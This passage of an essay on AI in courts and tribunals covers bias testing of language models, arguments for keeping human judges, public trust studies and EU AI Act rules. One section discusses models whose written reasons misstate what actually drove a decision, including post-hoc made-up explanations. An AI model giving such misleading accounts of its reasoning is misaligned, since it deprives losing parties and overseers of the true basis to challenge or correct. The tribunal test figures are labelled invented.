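A model that is unaffected by an openly sympathetic description of someone may still respond to a less obvious sign of who they are, such as dialect, as the research on African American English found. One possible reason is that a paragraph about a defendant's good character is easy to recognise as legally irrelevant, while his way of speaking is present throughout his evidence. A court therefore can't treat GPT-4o's lack of response to sympathetic descriptions as proof that a model is unbiased.

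Posner and Saran's experiments also do not test whether a model can properly weigh legally relevant personal details, which is the question that matters most for sentencing. The details they varied were all legally irrelevant, so a model was right to ignore them. In *R v Taylor*, the law required Justice Grice to consider the man's background. A separate test is needed to find out whether a model would give proper weight to a childhood like his, and even a model that passed would not settle whether mercy should be left to people.

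These results do not cover the newest models. The most recent model named in them is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), which uses US Supreme Court opinions, cites GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026. It studies legal-philosophical reasoning, so researchers would still need to repeat the sympathy experiments with those models.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

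A language model can write a fluent judgment, but Posner warned in his lecture that the reasons in it may not have produced the decision. Models learn from published opinions, which give the official explanation of each case and omit whatever else influenced the judge.

Human judges' written reasons can also omit what influenced their decisions. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges' reasons discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, and did not mention the defendant's character, which had a large effect. An appeal court could not have discovered this by reading those reasons. A model is easier to investigate because a tester can change one fact and run the case again, whereas a judge can't forget a case and decide it afresh.

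| | The decision changes with the fact | The decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons mention the fact** | The reasons may be accurate | The fact made no difference, even if the reasons say it did |
| **Reasons leave it out** | The reasons hide something that mattered | The model probably ignored the fact |

The judges in the war-crimes appeal belong in the bottom left of the table. A model that belonged there would be dangerous for the losing party, who would appeal against the stated reasons without ever learning the real one.

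### Testing a model before using it

Suppose a housing tribunal wants a model to recommend whether to postpone evictions, which the law allows if a tenant would otherwise suffer serious hardship. Staff take an old file and make two altered copies. One adds that the tenant volunteers at an animal shelter, which makes her likeable but is irrelevant. The other adds that she starts chemotherapy next week, which bears directly on hardship. They run each version through the model 100 times and also give each version to a different group of 20 adjudicators. The results are invented.

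| Version | Model postpones | Adjudicators postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 40 of 100 runs | 8 of 20 |
| Volunteers at a shelter | 58 of 100 runs | 9 of 20 |
| Starts chemotherapy | 42 of 100 runs | 16 of 20 |

The model fails on both facts. The volunteering raised postponements by 18, more than chance would easily explain, and the chemotherapy made almost no difference. Staff should then read the model's reasons, which are misleading if they describe the chemotherapy as an important factor. The tribunal needs to repeat the test with dozens of files, because 100 runs of one file show only how the model handles that file. Other irrelevant details worth changing include the tenant's name, her job and the landlord's social standing.

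Repeated runs also show how consistent the model is. If it postpones an eviction with probability p, the chance that two runs agree is:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two runs agree 96% of the time when p is 98%, but only 52% of the time when p is 40%, as it was for the original file. A tenant's result on that file would therefore depend heavily on when someone ran the model. The adjudicators were also split 8 to 12 on the original file, so replacing them with this model would not have made the result any more predictable. If the model had instead postponed in 98 of 100 runs, the tribunal would need to ask why it was so consistent on a case that divided experienced people.

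Staff should try several wordings of the instructions. Arbel and Hoffman cite the legal scholar Jonathan Choi's argument that models' legal judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing" and to the choice of model. Changing the order of the evidence is also worthwhile, since experiments have found that order can affect even judges. The files should be unpublished, so that they can't have been in the model's training data.

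The tribunal should record the date of each test and the model's exact version, settings and instructions, and repeat the test whenever the version, settings or instructions change. A supplier may replace a model within months, and the old results would then describe a system the tribunal no longer uses.

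## Choosing which decisions a human should make, and why

Suppose the housing tribunal improves its model until the model postpones evictions for seriously ill tenants and ignores their volunteering. The tribunal must still decide what to let the model do. The model could advise an adjudicator who decides every case, or it could decide cases itself while tenants who lose can appeal to a person. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) uses the term "cyborg justice" for both arrangements. The tribunal could also let the model decide cases without any human involvement.

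Chief Justice Roberts predicted in 2023 that "human judges will be around for a while" (Lat, *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*). Even if he is right, a tribunal needs to know why it wants a person involved, because the five main arguments for keeping one call for different arrangements.

### A correlation is not a legal reason

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to AI judges even if they never make a mistake. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. The Martian takes over as judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can only say that the particles were arranged so that a human judge's printer would have produced this order. A "syntax monster", which predicts judgments from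 patterns of words in earlier texts, could only describe those patterns, and neither answer gives Tom a reason to pay.

The argument has three premises:

- A legal decision should rest on a reason that at least attempts to justify it, such as a rule or a precedent.
- AI that learns from data bases its decisions on correlations.
- A correlation may explain or predict a decision, but it doesn't attempt to justify it.

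Human judges can easily meet this standard. Even a judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, because a rule is the right kind of reason. A machine that writes an excellent judgment still fails, because the reasons in the text did not produce the result. It would fail even if it were conscious and understood every word, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi is willing to assume.

The argument allows some uses of statistical prediction. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that a machine could replace an economist's daily market forecast, because nobody expects a forecast to justify anything. He also accepts traffic lights and breathalysers, because the law requires drivers to stop and the device only supplies a fact. By the same reasoning, a statute requiring the release of everyone with a low score on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would seem acceptable.

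One objection is that human judges may not know their own reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that this would be grounds for criticising courts rather than defending machines, and that people can reason consciously even though their brains run on physical processes. The war-crimes experiment makes his reply harder to accept, because the judges' written reasons left out what had influenced them. He finds juries harder to explain, since jurors give no reasons and may each have different ones. He suggests that juries decide only facts, or that each juror has a reason but keeps it secret, and admits that both answers may be inadequate.

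Ebrahimi Afrouzi's second premise, that an AI system that "decides" something is really predicting what people would regard as right, seems the weakest. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. A tester can also change the legal rule in a case and see whether a language model's decision changes as the new rule requires. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that such a test only reveals another correlation. The disagreement would then be about what makes a reason the real basis of a decision, which no experiment has settled.

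### Judging the opinion instead of the judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues instead that courts should evaluate an AI judge by its output and ignore its method. He proposes a test named after John Henry, a folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges would each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts would grade the opinions without knowing who wrote them, and the program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge.

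The panel would score each opinion by how well it persuades them that the result is right. To decide a case, the program would write the best opinion it could for each possible result and choose the most persuasive. Volokh accepts that the opinion might not describe how the program reached its result. He thinks the same is often true of human judges, for example when they try to explain why they believed a witness.

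Comparing the program with average judges is sensible, because most litigants will never appear before a great one. The test is also flexible, since a panel that wants compassionate decisions can give marks for compassion.

However, a wrong opinion may persuade a panel because it leaves out the loser's best evidence, so the panel would need the whole file and the loser's arguments. A good average can also hide a disastrous mistake, since a program might write better opinions than most judges in 99 cases and then order a deportation in the hundredth because it confused two people with the same name. Volokh himself says that fact-finding needs a different test, which matters for any case that depends on whether a witness is telling the truth.

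Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that many cases have no right answer before somebody decides them. In those cases, the losing party has to accept the result partly because a defensible process produced it, and reasons written afterwards can't supply that process. This objection is serious in hard cases but matters less in a claim over an unpaid invoice, where the contract gives a clear answer.

### A hearing before someone who can understand

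Another argument is that when the state makes a serious decision about someone, it owes that person a hearing as well as a correct result. A real hearing requires someone who understands what the person stands to lose, and only another human can fully understand what it is like to lose a home or a child.

Volokh finds this thought movingly expressed in a song that Yuliy Kim wrote in 1968 for two lawyers who defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The lawyer in the song sees that the judges are people like him, with grey hair and families, and thinks they should be ashamed not to understand other people. Volokh also quotes Kerr and Mathen, who argue that people learn to follow rules by growing up among others who follow them, which an AI judge has not done.

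Emotion may also help a judge see what matters. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that emotions involve an awareness of value. For example, a judge who has nursed a dying parent may see at once why a defendant who was doing the same ignored a letter from the court.

Volokh answers that people need compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges, and that a blind test can show who writes them. But this doesn't fully answer the argument, because a hearing may matter for its own sake. Software might write a better condolence letter than a friend, but a widow who learns that software wrote it may feel that nobody has offered her sympathy. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, similarly argues that debates about AI judges focus too much on results and too little on process, although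 he does not conclude that AI could never properly replace a judge.

A more damaging reply is that human judges often fail to provide such a hearing, as in Harris County's hurried bail hearings. Judges can also misunderstand people whose lives or cultures are unlike their own. The argument therefore supports giving people enough time before someone able to understand them, which a human's presence alone doesn't ensure. The listener must also be able to affect the result, so a tenant has not had a hearing if a kind official listens to their story but a model then decides without it.

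### Mercy and cases that no rule foresaw

Aristotle argued that laws have to be general, so cases will arise that the lawmaker did not foresee. Equity means correcting the law in such a case, as the lawmaker would have done if present. Mercy differs slightly, because a judge may show it even when the rule fits the case.

Suppose a rule ends a tenancy after three missed payments. One tenant misses the third because her bank froze her account by mistake. Whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking of people who could pay but didn't, or who had run out of money, so equity is a reason to let her stay. Another spends the rent on a last holiday with his children after learning that he is dying. The rule fits his case, but a judge might still show him mercy.

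Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, use "equitable justice" for discretionary moral judgment and "codified justice" for a system that puts standardisation above discretion. They expect AI to push courts towards codified justice because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. They also worry that it will make the law harder to understand, more dependent on data, and more alienating and disillusioning. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that they do not regard codified justice as new. The danger is that people's values will gradually change, so that once they are used to uniform results, they may see an exception for the dying tenant as an error.

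The argument makes the uncertain assumption that a system trained on past cases can't recognise a case unlike them. A language model can read about the frozen bank account and suggest an exception, and Volokh quotes Re and Solow-Niederman as calling it "an open question" whether programmers can build in equitable correction. There is still some reason for caution, because in the experiment with missing contract terms, models did much worse when the parties had agreed something unusual.

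Leaving mercy to people also risks favoritism. If a judge spares ten of 100 similar defendants because they remind her of her son, the other 90 have a fair complaint. Even if nobody has a right to mercy, defendants can expect a court not to grant it according to whom the judge likes. A judge who departs from a rule should therefore give a reason that would also apply to the next person in the same position.

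Having a person hear appeals may be enough to preserve mercy, even if a person doesn't decide every case, provided people with unusual cases can reach that person. For example, a tenant who can't pay her rent because her bank account is frozen needs to know that she can ask for an exception, and she needs an answer before she is evicted.

### Someone who must answer for the decision

A court can imprison people and take away their children. Many think that whoever uses such power must be open to questioning and blame, and that nobody can meaningfully blame a machine. If no human makes the decision, the developer can blame the data, the ministry can blame the developer, and the local official can blame the ministry.

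People still make important choices when decisions are automated, but those choices are harder to find. Solove and Matsumi cite Ifeoma Ajunwa's comparison of automated decision-making to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. The person in court may never learn who chose the model's goals and training data, whereas a judge signs the decision and swears an oath to be impartial.

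Volokh regards the oath and the judge's sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results. He thinks a machine that reaches such results more reliably doesn't need either. He adds that an AI judge would have no career to protect, whereas a human judge may want to please voters or win promotion.

Human judges are also less answerable than the argument implies. In many countries nobody can sue a judge for a wrong decision, and jurors don't have to explain their verdicts. An institution could accept responsibility for a model by correcting its mistakes and compensating the people it harms, and a victim might prefer that to knowing that a judge had signed the decision.

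Compensation can't give back a year spent in prison, so someone needs the power to correct a wrong decision while correction still helps. A person who can hear an appeal can do this. An official who approves hundreds of decisions a day without time to read them is much less useful, and takes the blame for decisions that somebody else has effectively made.

### Standards that change

Standards such as reasonableness and cruelty change as society does, and judges sometimes have to decide that an old answer is no longer acceptable. In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife. Judges had long treated marriage as consent, so a model that reproduced their decisions would have found for the husband.

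Re and Solow-Niederman worry that AI adjudicators might stay the same when events would lead human judges to change. Crootof warns of "technological-legal lock-in", in which rules become harder to change once they are built into software.

Volokh would deal with this by replacing AI judges every three years. Human evaluators, perhaps serving staggered eighteen-year terms, would choose the new ones. He points out that influential judges often keep the values they learned decades earlier, so a recently chosen program might be more up to date than they are.

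This is a good answer to the worry about speed. A language model is also trained on dissenting judgments and criticism of the law, so it could write an argument for changing a rule. But Volokh's proposal changes who can start that process. In *R v R*, the judges had to reconsider the old rule because of a particular case. Under the proposal, people harmed by an outdated standard might have to wait for the evaluators to choose a new program. Keeping human judges in the higher courts, with power to change the law, would address most of this concern without requiring them in every small case.

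*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) imagines a country founded in 2030 in which humans write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them but cannot update them. The model also gives advisory opinions, so people could find out how the law applies to them before they act. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute and leave changes to the legislature, must support such a system. The argument is most convincing for detailed rules. When a legislature uses a word like "reasonable", it chooses to leave part of the question to whoever decides the case.

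Lucy (2023) argues in *Algorithms and adjudication* that enthusiasts for algorithmic judges misunderstand what courts do in hard cases, because they expect certain and determinate answers where judges have to exercise judgment. In his view, they are therefore proposing to replace adjudication rather than improve it. Even if he is right, the replacement would not necessarily be worse, but its supporters would have to defend it as a new institution rather than a faster version of the old one.

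### What human decisions cost

Keeping human judges also harms people, though often less visibly. At the talk reported by Harvard Law School, Cass Sunstein said that our judgments at 10 a.m. on a Wednesday may differ from those at 7 p.m. on a Friday. He also thought a defendant's mugshot might sway a judge. In a 2022 article that Solove and Matsumi quote, he argues that algorithms avoid mental shortcuts, prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors.

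The evidence from Harris County and New York supports this argument. A man who stays in jail because the stricter magistrate was on duty has not received individual justice in any useful sense. It would be wrong to compare a machine's worst decisions with a human judge's most careful hearings.

But Sunstein's best evidence concerns forecasts. In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (2001), he argued that computer programs of the time could not reason by analogy as lawyers do, because this requires judging which similarities matter. Programs have improved greatly since then, but even a better forecast does not settle the value judgment. Solove and Matsumi doubt that an "accurate" punishment exists.

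Delay and cost are a separate problem. A tenant who waits nine months for a sympathetic hearing may have lost her home by then. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that courts are slow because governments underfund them, so nobody has to choose between backlogs and AI judges. That is a fair criticism of governments, but a tribunal still has to work with the budget it has.

Suppose the tribunal receives 2,000 cases a year and has 1,200 hours of adjudicators' time. If each case takes an hour, 800 people must wait until the next year. If a model decided 1,500 simple cases, the adjudicators could spend two hours on each of the other 500 and have 200 hours left for appeals. Someone who cares about human judgment could therefore support automating some decisions. The plan fails if the cases treated as simple are not, or if most of the losing parties appeal.

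### Why people and machines may combine badly

Solove and Matsumi doubt that two arguments for using machines work well for decisions about people. The "Awful Human Argument" is that machines should take over because people decide badly. The "Better Together Argument" is a compromise in which the machine advises and a person decides.

Numbers can draw attention away from things that are harder to measure. A child-protection official may have a neglect score of 20% and only a few sentences about how much a boy loves his grandmother. She can still consider that bond, but the score is easier to use and to defend later.

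People may also trust automated advice too readily and feel less responsible for the result. They may have to explain a disagreement at length, while agreeing takes no effort. Solove and Matsumi, drawing on Ben Green, describe a deeper problem. Organisations use algorithms to make decisions consistent, then ask people to provide flexibility, without saying which should take priority when the two conflict.

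These are good reasons not to assume that two imperfect decision makers will correct each other, though whether human review works in practice is also an empirical question. They apply equally to adding a human reviewer to an automated system and to giving a judge a score. It may help to let the tool make the forecast and leave the value judgment to the official, who should write down what else matters before she sees the forecast.

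### What people accept

For *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments in which 1,822 members of the public considered cases before either a human or an algorithmic judge. They also pooled results from their own studies, covering 3,039 people. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be faster and cheaper, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide.

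Trust in the algorithmic judge was especially low in emotionally complex cases, compared with technically complex or uncomplicated ones. People therefore seem to distinguish between kinds of difficulty rather than wanting a human for every hard case.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which participants judged the fairness of proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. The researchers also varied whether the parties had a hearing and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Participants generally thought the human proceedings fairer, but a hearing before the AI judge and a more interpretable decision both reduced the gap. In some conditions, participants considered the AI proceeding no less fair than a human one.

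In the same study, beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge would be mattered more to people's preference for human judges than doubts about whether the parties could speak or would be understood. This gives less support than one might expect to the argument that people need a judge who can understand them. If people mainly want an accurate judge, good evidence that a machine was more accurate might change their minds.

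These participants were imagining a court, and people who are about to lose a child might feel differently. But even a perfect survey could not show that a court is justified in using an AI judge. People can accept or reject a practice because of how familiar it is, whether or not it is fair. They may also be mistaken about the facts. If a model generates a clear but made-up explanation after reaching its decision, people may think the process fairer even though the decision is no better. Majority approval also does little for a person who loses because the model misinterpreted her dialect.

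Public acceptance still matters, because a court can't help people who avoid it out of distrust, and people may be less willing to obey a court they don't trust. If the public doesn't accept a sound arrangement, that is a reason to explain it well or delay it. But public acceptance doesn't show whether an arrangement is sound. Volokh's test has a similar limit, because a panel of experts can also accept a persuasive mistake.

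### Matching the arrangement to the decision

The table gives the least that would satisfy each argument if it is right.

| Argument | What it requires | Why less would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation is not a legal reason | A human who decides | Reasons added afterwards were not the basis of the decision |
| People deserve a hearing from someone who can understand them | A human who hears and can affect the result | A listener without influence offers only comfort |
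| Mercy and equity need unforeseen exceptions | A human who can be appealed to, with power to depart from the rule | The unusual case may look ordinary to the system |
| Someone must answer for the decision | A human who can be appealed to, with power to correct it | Blaming someone does not undo the harm |
| Standards change | A human who can be appealed to, with power to change the law | Past decisions may repeat a standard that people now reject |
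| Courts should judge the opinion, not its author | Only better reasons | Poor reasons would fail the blind test |

In bail cases, the arguments against automatic detention are much stronger than those against automatic release. A published rule could free low-risk defendants at once, as Harris County's does for most misdemeanors, and waiting for a human would only keep them in jail longer. Only a judge should order detention, and only after hearing the defendant. A tested score can help forecast the risk, but the judge has to explain why that risk justifies the loss of liberty.

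A **parole hearing** needs a human to hear the prisoner and decide, though the Pennsylvania study suggests that an interview won't improve the forecast. The board could therefore start with a risk estimate from a tested formula and use the hearing to let the prisoner correct the file, explain his plans and ask for mercy. If the board changes the estimate after meeting him, it should state the fact that led to the change.

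An **asylum credibility finding** is mostly about past facts, so the objection to relying on correlations has less force here than in sentencing. But nobody has shown that a machine can reliably recognise true asylum claims, and a mistake may send someone back to torture. A human should hear the applicant and decide, and another human should be available on appeal. People are also bad at detecting lies, but an official can ask about an apparent contradiction and change her mind when she hears the answer.

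For a **small contract claim**, such as a dispute over a £300 washing machine, a well-tested model could reasonably decide first. Volokh suggests trying AI judges in arbitration, and two businesses might freely choose a cheap, same-day decision. A consumer who clicked "agree" on a long form has hardly made that choice, so they should be able to appeal to a human who looks at the case afresh, at a cost proportionate to the claim. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would still object, since he thinks his argument applies even to automated payment orders. But with so little at stake and a real appeal available, most people would probably prefer a quick decision to a much later one from a human.

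## Meeting the legal rules on human decisions, explanation and challenge

A tool can predict well and still be unlawful to use. Anyone introducing one has to find out whether the law permits it, whether a human must make the decision, what explanation the affected person should receive, and how that person can contest the result.

In the European Union, many of these rules come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies directly in every member state. The Act bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, which are allowed but must meet extra requirements. It places duties on "providers", who develop a system and supply it under their own name, and "deployers", who use it. A court that uses a risk score is a deployer, and it is also a provider if it built the score itself.

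The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives many examples from courts and policing. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national regulators will probably follow them, so they are a good indication of how officials will read the law.

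### What the EU bans

The Act forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. A system that picked out a man as a likely burglar from his age, debts and address, when nobody suspected him of anything, would break this rule.

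The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if a use meets three conditions at once, which is a high threshold. *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, treats tools for parole and prisons as lawful because the person has already been convicted or is in custody on suspicion of an offence.

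This reasoning is stronger for parole than for bail. A prisoner seeking parole has usually been through a trial, while a defendant awaiting trial may be innocent. The exception also refers to a person's "involvement" in criminal activity, which most naturally means something he has already done. A pretrial score instead forecasts what he will do. The Commission evidently reads the exception broadly, since its examples include a score for young suspects in police detention, but the Court of Justice could disagree.

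A second ban covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not mention courts. It would probably protect court clerks, because a courtroom is also a workplace, but it would not stop a judge from using software to read emotions in a defendant's face. This difference is hard to defend, because faces are weak evidence of feelings in both cases and the defendant has more to lose.

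### What counts as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers most of the tools that adjudicators might consider.

| User | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Police, probation and prisons | Predicting offending or reoffending, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Asylum and immigration authorities | Detecting lies, assessing risks posed by migrants, helping to examine applications |
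| Courts and alternative dispute resolution | Helping to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts |
| Public benefit agencies | Evaluating who is eligible for essential benefits and services |
| Any user | Recognising emotions |

The Commission's examples for courts distinguish systems that help judges decide cases from systems that help run the court. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a system that drafts judgments is high-risk, even if it handles only small claims. Systems that transcribe hearings, remove names from judgments or assign cases by workload are not high-risk. A model that recommends whether to postpone evictions would almost certainly be high-risk.

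The distinction is sensible but leaves out some risks. The Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, yet treats transcription as a technical task. A system that mistranscribes a witness's dialect could change the outcome of her case without being classified as high-risk, so a court should test for such errors even if the AI Act does not require it.

Software that searches a file and shows where a subject comes up is also outside the high-risk group. Software that assesses whether an asylum applicant's statements are consistent is probably high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses includes assessing the reliability of evidence in asylum applications. An authority could still use it to find contradictions, but would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

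Dividing a system into small parts does not avoid the rules. Suppose one part extracts the facts of a claim, another finds similar cases, and a third suggests wording for the decision. The first might qualify as preparatory work if a court used it alone, but the European Commission would assess the three together because their combined output can influence the result.

The rules also depend on who commissions an expert. If a psychologist uses an AI system to prepare her report, the draft guidelines may treat her as acting for the court if the court appointed her, but they do not if the defence hired her. Because the judge may read the same analysis in either case, the judge should ask whether AI helped to produce an expert's report, whoever commissioned it.

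The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. A random forest, like the one used by Pennsylvania's parole board, clearly fits this definition. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) may not, because an official can add up its points by hand. If a score sheet is not an AI system, the Act does not apply to it, even though a wrong score can do just as much harm.

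The other gap is that a chatbot sold for everyday writing does not become high-risk merely because a judge asks it a legal question, since a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intended. A tribunal that turns the chatbot into a tool for recommending decisions may become a provider itself. The original developer would then have to share documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

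### Who must make the decision

Under the AI Act, a tool can still be high-risk if a human makes the final decision, which vendors often assure courts will happen. The Commission's draft says that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Article 14 of the Act makes human oversight one of the requirements for high-risk systems, but having oversight does not in itself show that the people responsible for it catch the system's mistakes.

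An exemption covers systems that do only minor work, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for an assessment, or improving something a person has already finished. A program that checks a judge's completed draft for unanswered factual questions could qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and the AI Act Service Desk says this excludes reoffending scores in criminal courts.

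A person can oversee a system without deciding each case. The Act comes closer to requiring a human decision in each case when police use live facial recognition in public places, because no decision with an adverse legal effect may rest solely on the system's output.

EU data protection law applies alongside the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case, which concerned a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a score can count as the decision if someone relies on it heavily. An organisation therefore can't assume that a person's signature makes the decision a human one. If officials at a housing tribunal almost always adopted a model's recommendation, a tenant could argue that the model had made the decision.

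The GDPR ruling is less directly relevant to a bail court, because a separate EU law, Directive 2016/680, governs personal data that authorities use to prosecute offences or carry out criminal penalties. A criminal court should therefore check that directive and the national law that implements it before relying on the ruling. A family court or housing tribunal is more likely to come under the GDPR.

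### Explaining and contesting a result

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, and the Court of Justice addressed explanations under the GDPR in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling. Whatever the legal minimum, a person needs enough information to find a mistake. For a PSA score, they need the facts entered, the points for each, and the rate at which people with that score had the recorded outcome. A defendant could then show that he was in custody elsewhere during one of the hearings he missed.

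He might also want to argue that the tool works badly for people like him, but he can't show this from his own file. The court can now check more easily. Testing a tool for bias may require data on ethnicity or health, which EU law normally protects strictly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows deployers as well as providers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

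An organisation may use the data only if anonymous or artificial data would be inadequate for the test, access is tightly controlled, and nobody passes the data to anyone else. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the normal retention period ends if that comes first. Deployers may run this test but don't have to, so a court can still choose not to check for bias. Canadian law goes further on this point, since *Ewert v. Canada* required the prison service to research whether its tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

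Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents about an AI system through the national regulator if they need them for their work. This may help where a vendor claims secrecy, as happened with iBorderCtrl. But it does not get the documents to the defendant in time for his hearing, so a court should settle what the defence may see before signing a contract with the vendor.

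### Which EU duties apply now

The European Union's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them, partly because technical standards and national systems for checking compliance were late. Some other duties already apply.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on predicting crime from profiling alone and on inferring emotions at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
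| Transparency duties for certain AI systems (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for the high-risk uses in the table above, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use before the requirements start | 2 August 2030 |

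The delay did not change when the transparency duties start, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. Courts must also take steps to help their staff understand the AI systems they use, although the Omnibus softened this duty so that it no longer requires a particular level of knowledge.

The last row of the table matters most to a court buying a tool now. If the court starts using a risk score in November 2027, the high-risk requirements will not apply until August 2030, unless the score's design changes significantly before then. The court could use the score on thousands of defendants before the law requires proper oversight of it. The court can avoid this by writing these requirements into the contract.

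### Rules outside the EU

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known US ruling on risk scores in sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score but required warnings with it. The decision binds only Wisconsin courts, so courts elsewhere must look to their own state's law on scores and their own rules on judges' use of AI. A warning is most useful if it gives the judge figures, such as how often local defendants with the same score had the recorded outcome. A general statement that the tool has limitations doesn't help the judge decide how much weight to give the score.

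India's Supreme Court has proposed a much stricter approach. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post that quotes the proposal, reports that the court published draft regulations for consultation in June 2026. They would forbid AI from deciding cases, predicting reoffending, assessing bail eligibility or evaluating witness credibility, and no authority could relax these bans. Courts could still use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research.

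The ban on using machines to judge credibility fits the evidence well, since nobody has shown that they can do it reliably in real cases. The ban on risk scores is harder to justify, because judges' own forecasts may be worse, as they were in the New York bail study. But a complete ban protects defendants from bad tools in courts that lack the staff to test them, which may be a good reason for it in a country with more than 56 million pending cases. The text was a draft for consultation and was not binding.

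UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued guidelines on AI in courts in December 2025. They are advisory, so a court that wants them to bind its staff would have to adopt them in its own rules.

Arbitration differs because the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator with a human reviewer. Before agreeing to such a service, a party should find out which disputes it accepts and whether the reviewer reads the evidence or only the draft award, since a reviewer who sees only the draft can't notice evidence the system left out. In the EU, a similar system would probably be high-risk, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that does work similar to a court's in alternative dispute resolution.

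### Two tools under the same rules

Suppose a criminal court in the EU is considering a machine-learning score for pretrial release and a camera system that reports defendants' emotions.

| | Pretrial score | Emotion analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Does an EU ban apply? | Yes, if the score rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Not to defendants, but probably to court staff |
| Is it high-risk? | Yes | Yes |
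| Does having a judge decide change that? | No | No |
| When do the high-risk requirements begin? | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Would India's draft allow it? | No | Not for judging credibility |

The court must first make sure that the pretrial score is based on verifiable facts about an alleged offence and not just on a profile of the defendant. This test does not apply to the emotion analyser, but the court should check the transparency duties in Article 50 before switching the analyser on, because those duties already apply and cover emotion recognition.

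The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of a face. Software that infers remorse only from the words of a letter would therefore fall outside the definition, but it would probably still be high-risk in a court because it helps the judge interpret the facts.

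Classifying either tool as high-risk under the AI Act does not make its use lawful. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk only "in so far as" other EU or national law permits it, so the court must also check its own rules of evidence and procedure. Those rules might not give a judge the power to film a defendant for this purpose.

The largest difference may appear once the high-risk requirements apply. The Commission says they are meant to ensure, among other things, that systems perform accurately and as intended. The provider of the pretrial score can compare its forecasts with records of missed hearings. The provider of the emotion analyser has no such record of remorse, so if it sells the system as a remorse detector, it is hard to see how it could demonstrate accuracy.

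## Giving the prediction to the decision maker and checking the result

Even an accurate score that a court has legal authority to use can fail to help, because the benefit depends on how judges use it and whether the orders they can make are effective. Before introducing a score, the court should decide how to present it to judges and how staff will check whether it helps.

### What the judge sees, and when

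Someone must decide who receives the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had its first randomized field trial, court staff gave it to the judicial officer and both lawyers. The defence could correct a mistake in the record, and the prosecutor could cite a high score to argue for cash bail. The trial compared cases in which everyone had the score with cases in which nobody did, so it can't show what difference the lawyers' access made.

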